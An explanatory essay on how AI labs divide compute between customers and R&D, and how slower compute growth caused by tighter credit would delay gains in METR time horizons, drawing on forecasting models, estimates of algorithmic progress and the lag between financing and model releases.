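Labs divide their compute between serving users and research and development (R&D), which includes training. OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 and gave more to R&D in 2024. Anthropic devotes a larger share to R&D, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In the first half of 2026, at most 27% of its $8.95 billion compute bill went to serving customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and its own use of its models. A year earlier, up to 44% went to serving customers.

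Most R&D compute goes to experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with about $500 million of it going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for test runs, basic research and producing synthetic training data.

If all five labs gave half their compute to R&D and a tenth of that to final training runs, 19 to 26 of every 100 AI chips running at the end of 2025 did R&D for these labs, and two or three of those trained a model for release. This estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to the four other companies, but total capex is clearly a very indirect measure of frontier training.

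A lab short of compute can move chips from customers to research, but only up to a point. If half of a lab's compute went to R&D and its total compute then doubled in a year instead of quadrupling, still growing R&D compute fourfold would take every chip. A lab that struggled to raise money would have a strong reason to move chips from research to customers if its margins were like those of Anthropic, which keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers.

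### The study of slower compute growth

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability with a "time horizon", the length of software task that a model completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time skilled people take. METR (2026) points out that a time horizon of eight hours doesn't mean people can hand over every eight-hour task, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

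From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, while the compute that labs spent on R&D also grew at a steady rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to the trend if compute growth slowed. Their model multiplies training compute by the efficiency of the lab's methods to get "effective compute", and assumes that the time horizon depends only on that. In terms of yearly growth rates:

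> Growth in time horizon = s × (growth in training compute + growth in efficiency)
>
> Growth in efficiency = r × growth in experimental compute

The second line comes from a standard economic model in which ideas get harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more research input. Whitfill and colleagues assume that this input is compute for experiments. If experiments and training grow at the same rate, the two lines combine:

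> Growth in time horizon = s × (1 + r) × growth in compute

If s and r stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

To check that s is constant, they compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same methods across sizes. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizons, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its training data, but the slope levelled off a little for the largest models. Because the test holds methods fixed, it can't show whether methods depend on compute, which is the more disputed assumption. The historical trends can't show this either, since any two series that grow steadily look proportional, as bond sales and capex did.

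The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, models reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than the trend implies. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the wait falls in the period of slower compute growth. If returns to compute diminish, and there were hints of this in the largest models, even a one-week time horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

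Those dates are outdated. The projections are from September 2025, before most of the labs' large financing deals, and time horizons have grown faster than the seven-month trend. The link between compute growth and capability growth is more useful to a forecaster than the dates themselves.

### Newer evidence and a rival model

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a response to METR's updated measurements, calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, although compute had not grown any faster. It inferred that capability may depend less on compute than the study implies. The article attributed the speedup to labs quickly scaling up reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, which initially used a small share of their compute. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share, labs can't keep scaling it up as fast, so it expected a return to the slower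 pace in 2026 or 2027. If this explanation is right, a new method can raise capability for a year or two without extra spending, and a forecast based on compute alone would miss that gain.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) instead assumes that the speed of progress depends on how much research compute a lab has, not on how fast that compute is growing, and that quadrupling it only doubles the speed. In its model, better AI also speeds up research, eventually making it ten times as fast for the same compute, and AI goes from automating coding to surpassing the best human experts in every scientific field in about 18 months.

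Halving compute growth from the start would stretch that to between 22 and 23 months under the same equations. The delay is much shorter than in the study by Whitfill and colleagues because a lab keeps progressing with the chips it already has. Both results follow from assumptions about research, not from observing a lab go through a slowdown.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress, or improvement in methods, by how much less compute it takes each year to train a model to a given level. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times less per year. The estimates differ partly because some cover only pre-training, the first stage of training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of 3 times a year for pre-training, and 3.5 and 10 times for the whole process. The 3.5 estimate is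 from Whitfill and colleagues, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37.

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress measure how quickly other models catch up with the best ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that algorithms become 16 to 60 times more efficient each year. It compares the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. These models often come from developers following the leaders, who can skip much of the leaders' experimenting. The estimate is therefore useful for forecasting when low-compute models will match today's best, but too high for forecasting how fast the best models will improve.

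Whether methods can improve without more compute matters more here than the exact rate of improvement. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an estimate that better methods had made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models to see how much each contributed, then added estimates from other papers. Together these explained less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with compute, and *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains to them. Over 11 years, a 22,000-fold gain is about 2.5 times a year, and a 100-fold gain is about 1.5 times a year.

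Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

> Capability = (the smaller of methods and compute) × compute

If methods and compute are both 100, capability is 10,000. Improving methods to 400 does not raise capability until compute grows too, and then capability rises to 160,000. A lab that discovered excellent methods during a credit squeeze would not benefit from them until it could get more chips.

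### AI's part in the research

AI systems now do some of the work of improving methods. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. OpenAI says the share of its research compute that runs coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Output is growing too, but more slowly. On 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged code that would have taken very high effort, up from 2% a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

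If this feedback became strong enough, models would improve faster and faster without more chips or staff, and forecasters could infer much less about capability from financing. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong it would have to be, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. A model gains about 6.5 points each time its effective compute grows 2.7-fold. They also assumed that methods improve in proportion to research effort. The feedback then sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

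Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since early 2025. They would have needed to be roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold. The researchers think the fourfold figure is probably too high but that the gain per point is rising, so the feedback could become self-sustaining in the near future.

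AI systems that do research also run on chips, so automating research doesn't remove its need for compute. A lab with less compute can run fewer agents and fewer of the experiments they design. Newer hardware eases this constraint a little, because the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Attempts to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute have been inconclusive.

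### If credit halved the growth of compute

Suppose a lab's compute normally quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, and that methods become 3.5 times more efficient. Tighter credit then halves the growth rate for two years, so compute doubles each year instead. One year looks like this:

> Normal: 4 × 3.5 = 14 times the effective compute
>
> Methods slow with compute: 2 × 1.9 ≈ 3.7 times
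>
> Methods improve independently: 2 × 3.5 = 7 times

The 1.9 is the square root of 3.5, because halving a growth rate means taking the square root of the yearly multiple. In the study, s is about 0.45, so a 14-fold rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon about 3.3-fold a year, which matches the seven-month trend. The table starts from a time horizon of one eight-hour working day:

| What happens to methods | Time horizon after two years | Delay |
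|---|---|---|
| No squeeze | 11 working days | None |
| They slow in proportion to compute (the study's main model) | 3.3 days | 12 months |
| Human researchers keep contributing (the study's variant) | 3.7 days | 11 months |
| Only gains that work at small scale continue | 4.3 days | 9 to 10 months |
| They keep improving 3.5-fold a year | 5.9 days | 6 months |

The fourth row uses Gundlach and colleagues' finding that about 46% of efficiency growth doesn't depend on scale. It is the most sensible central estimate, because in the row above it people are the only input besides compute, and the row below it leaves out the evidence that many methods need scale. Diminishing returns to compute would lengthen the delay, while stronger AI research could shorten it. Methods would have to improve 7-fold a year to cancel the squeeze completely.

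If time horizons were doubling every 3.5 months, the delays in the study's main model would last the same number of months, but the gap in capability would be larger. After two years, the unsqueezed lab's models would handle tasks 11 times as long as the squeezed lab's, instead of 3.3 times.

The results are also most doubtful for the longest tasks. In its original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected AI to automate much of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. Every row of the table ends in that range, where the assumption that only compute limits research is hardest to defend.

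This squeeze is far harsher than credit markets suggested in the autumn of 2026. After two years of it, the lab would have a quarter of the compute it had planned. A cap on hyperscaler borrowing might cut 2027 capex by 12% at worst. If the labs' compute fell by the same proportion, the study's main model implies a delay of about one month. Even the full range of the 2027 capex forecast, from $1,000 billion to $1,275 billion, changes the timing by only about two months. Capability depends on proportional increases in compute, so a forecaster's view of methods matters more than the last $100 billion of capex. A lower growth rate sustained for years would still add up to a long delay.

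### Money raised now and models released later

Anthropic's accounts show that raising money does not immediately improve a company's models. By 30 June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A forecaster who assumed that all the money raised had been spent on compute would have overestimated that spending by more than $100 billion.

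Anthropic also links its current compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. On that schedule, capacity ordered in December 2026 would come online between December 2027 and June 2028. If experiments, training and testing then took six months, the first models to benefit would appear in the second half of 2028. Construction delays would push that back.

A lab can get compute sooner by renting chips that are already running. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The deal moved compute from a rival to Anthropic without adding to the world's total. A forecast for one lab should therefore count such a deal immediately, but a forecast for all frontier labs combined should leave it out.

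A credit squeeze would affect models after a similar delay, partly through the labs' suppliers. Anthropic has signed deals worth up to about $86 billion with the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda, about a tenth of its total commitments. Either side can end most of the Lambda deal if Lambda doesn't secure its data-centre lease in time. If lenders refused to back such a site, the effect on Anthropic's models might not show for a year or more, and new releases would meanwhile keep improving on chips ordered earlier.

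Today's models therefore reflect spending decisions from 2025 and before, so comparing 2026 bond sales with 2026 benchmark scores would get the order of events wrong. With the same lag, the first models to benefit substantially from the hyperscalers' heavy borrowing, which began in September 2025, should appear between spring and autumn 2027.
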